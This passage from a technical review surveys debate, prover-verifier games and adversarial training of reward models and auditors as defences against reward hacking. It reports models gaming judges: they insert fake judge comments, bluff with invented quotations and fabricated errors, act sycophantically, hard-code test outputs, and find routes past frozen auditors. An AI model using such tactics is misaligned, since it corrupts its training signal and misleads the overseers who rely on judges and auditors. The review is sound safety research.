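(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45 percent.

This percentage is uncertain because both differences are small and only one run used the answer key. At the lower end of that run's 95 percent interval (75.85 percent), the same gain would be about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they say this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

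The researchers regard what happened after accuracy peaked as more important. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak, whereas without one it fell even as the reward kept rising. A designer with an answer key could stop training before accuracy fell, but wouldn't need an AI judge. On tasks without a key, the designer can't tell from the reward when accuracy begins to drop.

Debate took longer to reach its peak because the researchers used only half of each batch to improve Alice's solutions and cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable.

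In the single-player version, Alice began to insert comments into her solutions written as if by the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90 percent of cases by the time training was 30 percent complete, and in almost all cases by the 60 percent mark. She also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate version, Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but she did not show the same hacking behaviours.

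### How the judge's correlation with the truth reveals gaming

To track gaming during training, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key. They counted true positives (TP, correct answers that the judge accepted), true negatives (TN, wrong answers it rejected), false positives (FP, wrong answers it accepted) and false negatives (FN, correct answers it rejected). The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, combines the four counts:

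MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The following invented example has 100 answers, 70 of them correct. For simplicity, the judge votes once on each.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average reward | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
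|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player games the judge | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.69 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Alice games the judge | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.92 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Bob games the judge | 20 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.21 | 49% | 0.28 |

The share of right verdicts is a poor warning sign when Alice is gaming the judge. It falls only to 74 percent, and a judge that accepted every answer without reading it would still be right 70 percent of the time. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) drops sharply whichever player is fooling the judge, so the researchers defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC over the course of training.

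In the single-player runs, the MCC fell steadily while the reward rose. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. The single player's accuracy also fell, so an improving policy can't be the main reason for its falling MCC. Without the accuracy result, the falling MCC wouldn't prove gaming, because an improving policy may leave only subtle mistakes, which are harder for a judge to spot.

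Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to fool the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. When the reward came from the answer key, the policy earned much more reward on its training problems than on held-out ones. This gap was much smaller when the reward came from either version of the judge. The contrast grew when the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems. The researchers suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to the question. If so, a few exploitable tasks in a large training set could teach a policy habits it then uses on all the others.

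### Weaker judges and players told to mislead

The judge in the main experiment could solve most of the problems without help, so it may rarely have needed the critique. To make it rely more on the players, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. They also tried a longer game in which Alice answers Bob's critique before the judge decides.

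Gaming set in faster with the weakened judge. The single-player version did worst, adding a critique helped, and adding both a critique and a rebuttal helped most. With the rebuttal, accuracy on held-out problems nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with a critique alone. The rebuttal had not helped the ordinary judge in preliminary runs, so the extra round seems to make up for a weaker judge.

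Against the weakened judge, Bob relied mostly on bluffs. He invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, which easily swayed the judge. Alice's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates, but neither player argued in later turns as the researchers had hoped.

Another set of runs tested whether the game could overcome bad intentions, at least when they came from an instruction. The researchers told Alice to give wrong final answers. At first she complied, and sometimes revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in her solution. She then learned during training to ignore it, presumably because correct solutions were the easiest way to win. Her peak accuracy was about the same as in the normal version, with or without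 a critic. As before, the judge resisted gaming for longer with a critic present.

Bob was harder to correct. When told to argue for the wrong verdict before the weakened judge, Bob fabricated arithmetic errors and often fooled the judge, so training did not remove this behavior. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary Bob.

Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a relatively mild test. A model that acquired misaligned aims in earlier training might not give them up as readily as it ignores an instruction in a prompt.

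### When the critic games the judge

All these results depend on a limit on how much Bob may write. In preliminary runs without one, Bob, the opponent meant to prevent gaming, learned to game the judge himself. The judge tended to favour longer text, so his critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed.

Bob's position makes this easy because he sees Alice's solution before he writes and can fit his attack to it, while Alice has to write something that will survive any attack he might choose. His reward also gives him no reason to admit that a solution is correct. He often did so anyway early in training, but rarely by the end. After training, he behaved the same way whether his instructions told him to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against Alice.

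Kenton and colleagues dealt with the problem by limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. Bob could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results, and the researchers pooled them in the main comparison. At the 150-word limit, Bob became more aggressive, used more bold type and occasionally dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy held steady.

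Bob did not become honest under the limits. He often pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won him a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. The limits seem to have worked by weakening empty persuasion enough that the correctness of Alice's answer still decided most debates.

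Length limits also restrict honest criticism. A critic can point out a dropped minus sign in 20 words, but a subtle error may need a page of explanation, and a judge who doesn't see that explanation may side with Alice. In some debate protocols backed by proofs, a critic only has to name one bad step, which takes few words. Here, the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. Even if Bob exposed a flawed step, the judge might still have to work out the answer itself, because a flawed argument can reach the right number.

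Apart from the problem of length, a critic can know that an answer is wrong and still get no reward for explaining why. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept Alice fixed and used the answer key to train Bob, the critic. Bob learned to classify her answers as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that its initial verdict was too hard to change.

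Turning the objective into a game was supposed to make patches like the word limit unnecessary. This patch is better than most because one simple rule covered every problem, and designers would have seen the need for it even without an answer key. The rewards alone show when a critic wins nearly every debate, but a critic that wins only 10 percent more often than it should would be much harder to notice. Kenton and colleagues say that gaming by the critic is probably the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the players.

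### An experiment in which the judge got worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment by another team, which also trained debaters on competition mathematics but emphasised gaming. Both players were Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The share of correct solutions rose during training and ended between the shares reached by training a single player and by using true answers as the reward. But in the longer version of the game, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions after about 50 training steps.

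The critic had learned to condemn everything harshly, for example by insisting that a solution was incomplete and fell short of a proof. In the longer game, it often agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in its closing statement, when the other player could no longer reply.

Solutions could improve even as the judge got worse, because the policy learns from differences in reward between its attempts. In the last row of the table above, the judge accepts only 29 percent of correct answers but 3 percent of wrong ones, so being correct still raises the expected reward by about 0.25. When Alice games the judge, she gets 0.97 for a correct answer and 0.80 for a wrong one, a difference of only 0.17. A critic who makes the judge too harsh can therefore do less damage than a proposer who makes it too lenient. But if the critic wins every time, correct and wrong answers get the same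 reward, and the policy can't learn from it. This may be why accuracy collapsed when Bob had no word limit.

The two experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, but the judge did hold up better in DeepMind's. Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the task as an explanation. Before training, the Qwen model in the other experiment could already solve most of the problems and recognise most correct solutions. If 90 percent of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 10 percent of debates, and every further win requires a false objection. DeepMind's policy got about a quarter of the held-out problems wrong even at its best, so honest criticism was rewarded more often.

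Model strength probably mattered too. When the other team used the 30-billion-parameter model as its own judge, the judge deteriorated more slowly. This agrees with the DeepMind runs, in which Bob's bluffs worked much better on the weakened judge.

The two teams also limited the players differently. The other team capped each piece of text, including private reasoning, at 768 tokens (word fragments), or somewhat under 600 English words. This gave its critic about four times as much space as Bob had under DeepMind's loosest limit, but it restricted the private reasoning that might have helped both players find real errors. DeepMind kept critiques short and left private reasoning unrestricted. The fact that the critic spoke last can't alone explain the difference in results, because Bob also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment.

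Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and the other team's published curves come from a single random seed. That team suggests penalising objections that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their closing statements simultaneously. It says it doesn't yet know whether such changes would make the game robust or whether each fix would be followed by a subtler exploit.

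### Does the critic need training?

Since a trained critic learns to game the judge, an untrained one might be safer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 with best-of-N selection, a cheap stand-in for training. Instead of updating a model, the researchers draw n answers from it and keep the one that the judge scores highest. If a pool holds N answers and i is an answer's rank counted from the bottom, the chance of selecting that answer is

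(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ.

In a pool of 50, the highest-scoring answer has a 2 percent chance of being drawn in one draw and an 18 percent chance in ten. More draws therefore put more pressure on the judge, and the researchers could set the number of draws separately for each player.

The researchers tested debate on 28 questions covering programming, visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 collection and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was a smaller Qwen model that answered yes or no without reasoning. For each question, the debaters generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at about $500 per question. The researchers then calculated each solution's average score against critiques selected to lower it, and used that score to select among the solutions.

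Programs selected by the judge's score alone were more likely to win and less likely to be correct. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this, and it also helped with the Lean proofs. On the visual puzzles, by contrast, selecting by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques barely changed the solutions' average accuracy on any of the three tasks.

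One programming problem shows how a stronger critique can matter. A walker starts at the centre of a star with N arms of M points each and moves to a random neighbouring point at every step. The task is to compute the average number of steps it takes to visit every point. The program used an incorrect formula, N × M × (N × M + N − 1), fitted to a single example. With two arms of one point each, the formula gives 6.

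A weak critique also calculated 6 for this case and called the match accidental. The judge still gave the program a 59 percent chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated 4 and called the case a definitive counterexample, and the judge lowered the chance to zero. The true value is 5, because the first step reaches one end and the walk from there to the other end takes four steps on average. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails, but the judge accepted it despite its wrong value.

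Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer, because in their preliminary runs debate against a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. Differences in optimisation pressure may explain the disagreement. Choosing the best of ten or twenty answers is weak optimisation compared with a full training run. It also works on one question at a time, so the policy can't learn from it a trick that fools the judge on every question. A fixed critic may be good enough until the policy has learned what the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment likewise says that training the critic may start to help only when the proposer begins to exploit the untrained one. It adds that its sample was too small to detect modest benefits.

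Even without any training or selection, some critics don't help some judges. Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model propose an answer, a copy of it agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

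| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

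The three large gains are statistically significant, and the two small changes are not. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points. The debater's lead over the judge in solving problems doesn't predict whether the critic helps. The debater led by 13 points in the second row, where the critic didn't help, and by 9 points in the first row, where it did.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that did match the pattern. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs without a gain, and the judges in those pairs checked much less often once they had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable.

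Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. For training, approving wrong answers is the more harmful mistake, since rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. But these critics were free to agree and gained nothing from either verdict, so the experiment doesn't show how judges would fare against a critic rewarded for getting answers rejected.

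### Beyond problems with an answer key

The games in these experiments are much simpler than the ones with the strongest proofs. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debate, in which one player splits a claim into parts and the other assigns a probability to each. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions, and a stronger model checked the final subclaims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and nearly all the estimator's probabilities were close to one half.

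Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may not find an equilibrium even if that equilibrium has good properties. This may well be true, but their results are weak evidence for it. Their main measure of how far the prover had moved from its starting point stayed almost flat, so the prover had hardly changed and the incentives had no chance to take effect. The models were also small and couldn't break a question into sensible parts, so we can't infer much from them about what larger models would learn.

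The larger gap is that researchers test debate on mathematics, code and puzzles, while designers need it most on tasks where they don't know the right answers. Researchers choose these subjects because they can measure gaming only where the answers are known. Kenton and colleagues give open-ended research, summaries of very long documents and choices between competing values as examples of the harder tasks, and expect a judge to have more trouble telling plausible arguments from sound ones there. A judge that doubts a critique in mathematics can redo the calculation, but when comparing two research plans it may have only the arguments to go on. The habits Bob acquired (confident tone, invented quotations, objections to wording) would then be harder to discount.

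Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on less mechanical questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions covered little-known facts about science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers chose the human judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

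People chose the true statement 41.3 percent of the time before reading the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. Among those who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and it ended only 7.6 points above the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

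AI judges did not benefit as reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Three small open models also became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. This matters because AI judges would have to supply most of the verdicts in training.

The subject of the arguments may matter as much as who judges them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges who explained their verdicts tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, although the sample was small. If this holds more widely, debate will work best on questions that such evidence can settle and worst on questions of value or taste.

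The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study had not trained against their judges, so even the human result doesn't show how people would cope with a critic that had learned over thousands of debates what persuades them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to extend debate training to tasks without known correct answers, and suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. Such a judge could reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge used in training. But if both judges share a weakness, a policy that exploits it will appear to improve.

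## Training the referee against an attacker

In DeepMind's debate experiments, the judge stayed fixed while both players learned, so any weakness it started with remained. Other designs also train the referee. An attacker searches for outputs that the referee scores too highly, the designers add these to the referee's training data with corrected labels, and the attacker searches again against the retrained referee. This helps only if the new labels are right, and the designs differ mainly in where they get them.

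### Prover-verifier games

The easiest case has an answer key. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider a verifier that has to answer a yes-or-no question it can't answer alone. A more powerful prover sends it a message and always argues for yes. The verifier is rewarded for being right, so their interests align when the correct answer is yes, and the prover becomes an attacker when it is no. The verifier should end up complete, meaning that some prover can convince it of every true yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one.

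Whether this happens depends on who commits first. Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game and found only two in which every equilibrium gives a complete and sound verifier. In both, the verifier commits to its strategy before anyone sees the question.

If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send noise. Suppose half the correct answers are yes, and the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to yes. If the messages reveal the truth, the verifier might give yes a probability of 99 percent when it is correct and 1 percent when it is not, so the prover's average loss is 2.3. With uninformative messages, the verifier can only give yes 50 percent, and the loss falls to 0.69. When the two choose at the same time, good equilibria exist, but so does one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

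In one experiment, Anil and colleagues hid a small plus sign in a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares. The verifier had to identify the colour of the plus but could see only part of the grid, so it used the prover's messages to choose where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the prover's messages directly. All of the verifier's yes answers were correct under the first attack, and 99 percent were correct under the second. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover had no correct yes answers under either attack. The researchers warn that convincing false proofs may still exist but be hard to find.

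Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models from the GPT-4 family, using school mathematics problems with known answers. One model plays two provers, a helpful one trained to write correct and convincing solutions and a "sneaky" one trained to write wrong but convincing ones. A much smaller verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Both models restart from their original weights each round. Only the verifier's training data changes between rounds, to include solutions from earlier provers.

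The provers' reward depends first on persuasion. A solution that the verifier scores at or below the average for that problem gets −1, whether it is right or wrong. A solution that scores above the average gets the difference as its reward, with a minus sign if the solution doesn't fit the prover's role. A sneaky prover whose solution scores 0.8 above average therefore gets 0.8 if the solution is wrong and −0.8 if it is right. Kirchner and colleagues also tried checking the role first and persuasion second, but the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the two provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style without learning to find the mistake.

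With the first rule, attackers needed more training in each round to find a convincing wrong solution. To check that this was not just because the two provers shared weights, the researchers also trained separate attackers with three different rewards. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

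A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause, but they also suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. This gives some reason to doubt that a policy and a referee of equal strength will keep each other in check, at least if they are copies of one model.

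The game was also meant to keep solutions readable. When the researchers rewarded a prover only for correct answers, people with 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging its work. After several rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model. But the helpful prover got about 60 percent of problems right, compared with about 80 percent for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

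In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid this loss by first training a solver only to get the right answer, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator, which knows the correct answer, argues for a wrong one. The solver got 57.0 percent of held-out problems right, the translations 56.9 percent, and a prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3 percent. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters for the translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee say the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

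In all these games, the verifier learns which solutions are wrong from the answer key. A verifier trained this way might be useful on later problems that have no key, but Kirchner and colleagues did not test this beyond school mathematics. They leave training with few or no known answers to future work.

### Using a second reward model to label exploits

Most language-model training uses tasks without a key, where the referee is a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score responses. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attack one reward model and use another to judge whether the attack worked. They call the method Adv-RM. If R₁ is the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the second, the attacker receives

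R₁ − λ × R₂

as long as R₁ is higher than the average score of the original policy's responses to the same prompt. Otherwise it receives a much lower reward. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so the attacker gains most from responses that the second model strongly dislikes. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 on the first model and −2 on the second earns the attacker 21. A good response that scores 1.5 and 1.2 earns −10.5.

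The attacks worked on leading reward models, including some much larger than the attacker, which had 8 billion parameters. Human annotators checked pairs of responses and agreed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in all the pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83 percent for NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model and 79 percent for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the smaller NVIDIA model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger NVIDIA model to responses without punctuation.

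To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues keep the attacks on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each attack with an ordinary response, label the ordinary one as better, add about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attacker no longer succeeded. A policy trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model, but this took about three times as much computing. Its best performance in their simulated setting was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training could go on longer before the policy began to exploit the reward.

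Disagreement between the two models is a useful label only when it is large. It had almost no correlation with quality across ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 across the attacker's responses. Disagreement also can't reveal a fault that both models share. For example, if the same annotators preferred confident answers in both training sets, both models would score overconfident answers highly, and the attacker would not be rewarded for producing them.

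### Adversarial Reward Auditing

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a separate auditor trained to recognise undeserved scores. In the first stage, a language model called the hacker learns to exploit the reward model while the auditor learns to detect the exploits. In the second stage, a new policy goes through ordinary training, with its rewards lowered according to the auditor's verdicts.

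The hacker's reward is

R + 0.5 × ln A,

minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. R is the reward model's score, and A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. If A is 0.9, the hacker loses only 0.05, but if A is 0.1 it loses 1.15. It therefore does best with responses that score highly and look honest to the auditor.

The auditor is a small network that receives the 4,096 numbers the reward model computes just before reducing them to a single score. It doesn't receive the response itself. Beigi and colleagues expected these numbers to contain signs of exploitation that the score leaves out. They tested this on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model's averages were almost the same, 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The auditor's were 0.89 and 0.21, and those of GPT-4, given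 only the text, were 0.78 and 0.34.

To train the auditor, the researchers need examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are responses that people preferred in the original preference data, checked against a measure of real success on the task. The exploits come from the hacker, but some of its high-scoring responses may be good, so the researchers select them with a suspicion score,

S = (1 − C) × G.

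G is the amount by which the hacker's response outscores the one people preferred, divided by the gap in score between the preferred and rejected responses. If the rejected response scores 0.3, the preferred one 0.7 and the hacker's 0.9, G is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the hacker's response doesn't outscore the preferred one, G is 0.

In the space of those 4,096 numbers, C compares the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one with the direction from the rejected response to the hacker's. C is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If C is 0.9, the response in the example improves on the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred response does, and S is 0.05. If C is 0.2, the response gets its high score in some other way, and S is 0.4.

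This rule would also flag a response that is better than the preferred one in a way the pair of examples doesn't show. Such mistakes seem to have been rare in the experiments, but perhaps only because good high-scoring responses were rare. Among the high-scoring coding responses that the researchers plotted, 2 were genuine and 303 were exploits. A larger share of a stronger policy's high-scoring responses would be genuine, so the rule would wrongly flag more of them. Comparing directions added little. The full auditor ranked a genuine response above an exploit 82 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for an auditor trained on examples selected by G alone.

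### How the auditor changes the reward

In the second stage, the policy's reward is

R × A^γ,

where γ sets how severe the auditor is. Take two responses with the average scores from the test above and set γ to 2:

genuine response: 0.91 × 0.89² ≈ 0.72

exploit: 0.89 × 0.21² ≈ 0.04

With the reward model alone, the genuine response would have scored only 0.02 higher than the exploit, so a slightly better exploit would have scored higher. With the auditor, the genuine response receives about 18 times as much reward as the exploit. If γ is too high, the rule also reduces the reward too much for good responses that the auditor can't classify confidently. The best values of γ were 2 for two of the tasks and 3 for the third, but finding them required a measure of real performance.

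The multiplication works as intended only if R is positive. If an exploit scores −1 and A is 0.2, multiplying by A² raises its reward to −0.04. Many reward models give negative scores, so a designer would first have to shift or rescale them.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three known forms of gaming: sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees; needless length; and code gaming, such as hard-coding the outputs that visible tests check for. The table shows the results on two of these for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

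| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code gaming | Programs that pass held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None with the reward model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward multiplied by the auditor's score | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

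The auditor removed almost all of the extra sycophancy that ordinary training had caused and kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness. On the third task, it reduced the average response length from 341 to 157 tokens, close to the original model's 142. The results were similar for two other models of about the same size.

On coding tasks, the auditor cut gaming by 38.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training, but the share of programs that passed held-out tests rose by only 1.3 points. So in most cases where the auditor prevented gaming, the model seems to have written a program that simply failed. This is still an improvement, because a plain failure is easier to notice than gaming, but the auditor did little to improve the model's programming ability.

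The gaming rates also depend on GPT-4's classification of which programs counted as gaming. In the earlier test, GPT-4 was only moderately good at telling exploits from genuine responses. Bukharin and colleagues found a larger gap between human and AI judgments of attacks on the same reward model. People confirmed 83 percent of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, while Llama 405B, a large open model, confirmed 24 percent. A policy could in principle have moved from gaming that GPT-4 detects to gaming that it doesn't. The held-out tests, which are less open to this doubt, show no hidden loss.

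### Whether a frozen auditor stays reliable

The auditor did better than a reward model retrained on the same hacker's responses. Beigi and colleagues say this is because the retrained model is a one-time repair that the policy can eventually get around, whereas the auditor acts throughout training. But they freeze the auditor in the second stage to keep the rewards stable, so it is a one-time repair too. Its advantage must come from something else, perhaps its inputs, its repeated training against a changing hacker or the way the multiplication cancels a high score.

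Multiplying a fixed reward model by a power of a fixed auditor's score gives another fixed reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that some change of policy will raise such a reward while lowering the true return, unless the reward ranks policies exactly as the true return does. Training may never find such a change, and Beigi and colleagues argue that it is unlikely to, because the auditor has already been trained against a hacker rewarded for evading it and an ordinary policy should put less pressure on it.

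The formulas don't clearly support this. When R is positive, maximising R × A² is equivalent to maximising ln R + 2 × ln A, so the policy gains from evading the auditor just as the hacker did. When scores are near 0.9, a 1% rise in A makes up for a fall in R of about 0.018 for the policy, but only 0.005 for the hacker. If the scores are on the same scale in both stages, the policy's incentive to raise A is over three times as strong. Its penalty for drifting from its starting point was also half the hacker's.

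The policy can score well with both the reward model and the auditor by doing good work, an advantage that the hacker's reward formula doesn't show. In one test, Beigi and colleagues trained the hacker itself on the multiplied reward, and its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44. The pressure to cheat was therefore lower, as they claim, but still considerable, even though the auditor was still learning.

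A policy that tries enough different exploits can get one past an auditor even if the auditor's error rate is low. At the chosen settings, the auditor misclassified between 4 and 9 percent of responses of each kind. If it misses 5 percent of exploits and a policy tries 50 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent, assuming the misses are independent. Training would then make that exploit more common, and a frozen auditor would keep missing it.

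Kirchner and colleagues provide the closest evidence on what happens next. In a variant of their game, they dropped the two roles and trained a policy only to maximise a frozen verifier's score, until fewer than 20 percent of its answers were correct. They then added its solutions to the verifier's training data and repeated the process. Later verifiers generally took longer to break, and some of the larger ones were still unbroken after all 8,000 steps. But the verifiers' robustness to other attacks improved only in some cases.

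So Beigi and colleagues' claim is plausible for training runs like theirs, where real performance kept pace with the reward under the auditor. It is much less secure for a larger policy or a longer run. The natural check, which Anil and colleagues used, is to freeze the auditor and train a new attacker against it with far more resources than the original had.

### Exploits that spread to other tasks

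An auditor may also meet exploits from tasks it never trained on. Beigi and colleagues trained hackers on one task and tested them on the others, apparently with the older Llama-2-7B. Training a hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. Kenton and colleagues also found that a policy's tricks for fooling a judge carried over to new problems.

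Detection transferred less evenly between tasks. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length and tested on the other ranked a genuine response above an exploit 75 to 77 percent of the time. When auditors were trained on code and tested on either of the other tasks, or the reverse, the figure fell to 55 to 62 percent, where guessing gives 50. Multiplying rewards by the score of an auditor trained on sycophancy still reduced code gaming from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, but an auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6 percent.

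Training one auditor on every known kind of exploit worked nearly as well as training a separate auditor for each, but it doesn't help with kinds that nobody has thought of. A model that learns to cheat on a badly designed coding task could therefore also cheat in a conversation where the auditor is poorly trained to detect it.

### A referee with an archive

One response is to give the referee a permanent archive of the exploits that past versions of the policy attempted, as in the proposal for paired confessions and referee reports described earlier. The referee can use the archive to write new tests, and the designers add to it whenever a confession or an audit reveals a new exploit. The policy can't read the archive, so earlier exploits affect it only through the changes that training made to its weights. To fool the referee, the policy should therefore need an exploit that isn't in the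 archive.

Some of the methods above already use this idea on a small scale. Kirchner and colleagues keep solutions from earlier provers, and Beigi and colleagues store up to 1,000 of the hacker's responses that the auditor still misses. Cutting that store to 250 raised code gaming from 18.4 to 25 percent, while expanding it to 2,000 made almost no difference. Adding more examples can do harm if they are too similar. Bukharin and colleagues got worse policies when they added many more than 1,000 attacks, probably because the reward model overfit to the peculiarities of the attacks.

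An archive holds only the exploits that someone detected, so it lacks the ones that got past every check and were rewarded in training. The proposal therefore includes, besides its random audits, a group of referees trained on different data, and the designers pick a few at random for each task. An exploit then has to work on referees with different blind spots. But if the policy also has to predict what the referee will find, as in the paired reports, training it to predict better may teach it where those blind spots are.

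A referee rewarded for finding faults may find too many. A coding model facing such a referee might learn to fill every program with needless checks. Worse, the referee could write tests that depend on an odd reading of the instructions, so that no program written in good faith would pass. The proposal lets the model appeal against such tests, or requires the referee to justify each one as a fair reading of the task. Someone still has to judge the appeal or justification.

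### When nothing says what counts as an exploit

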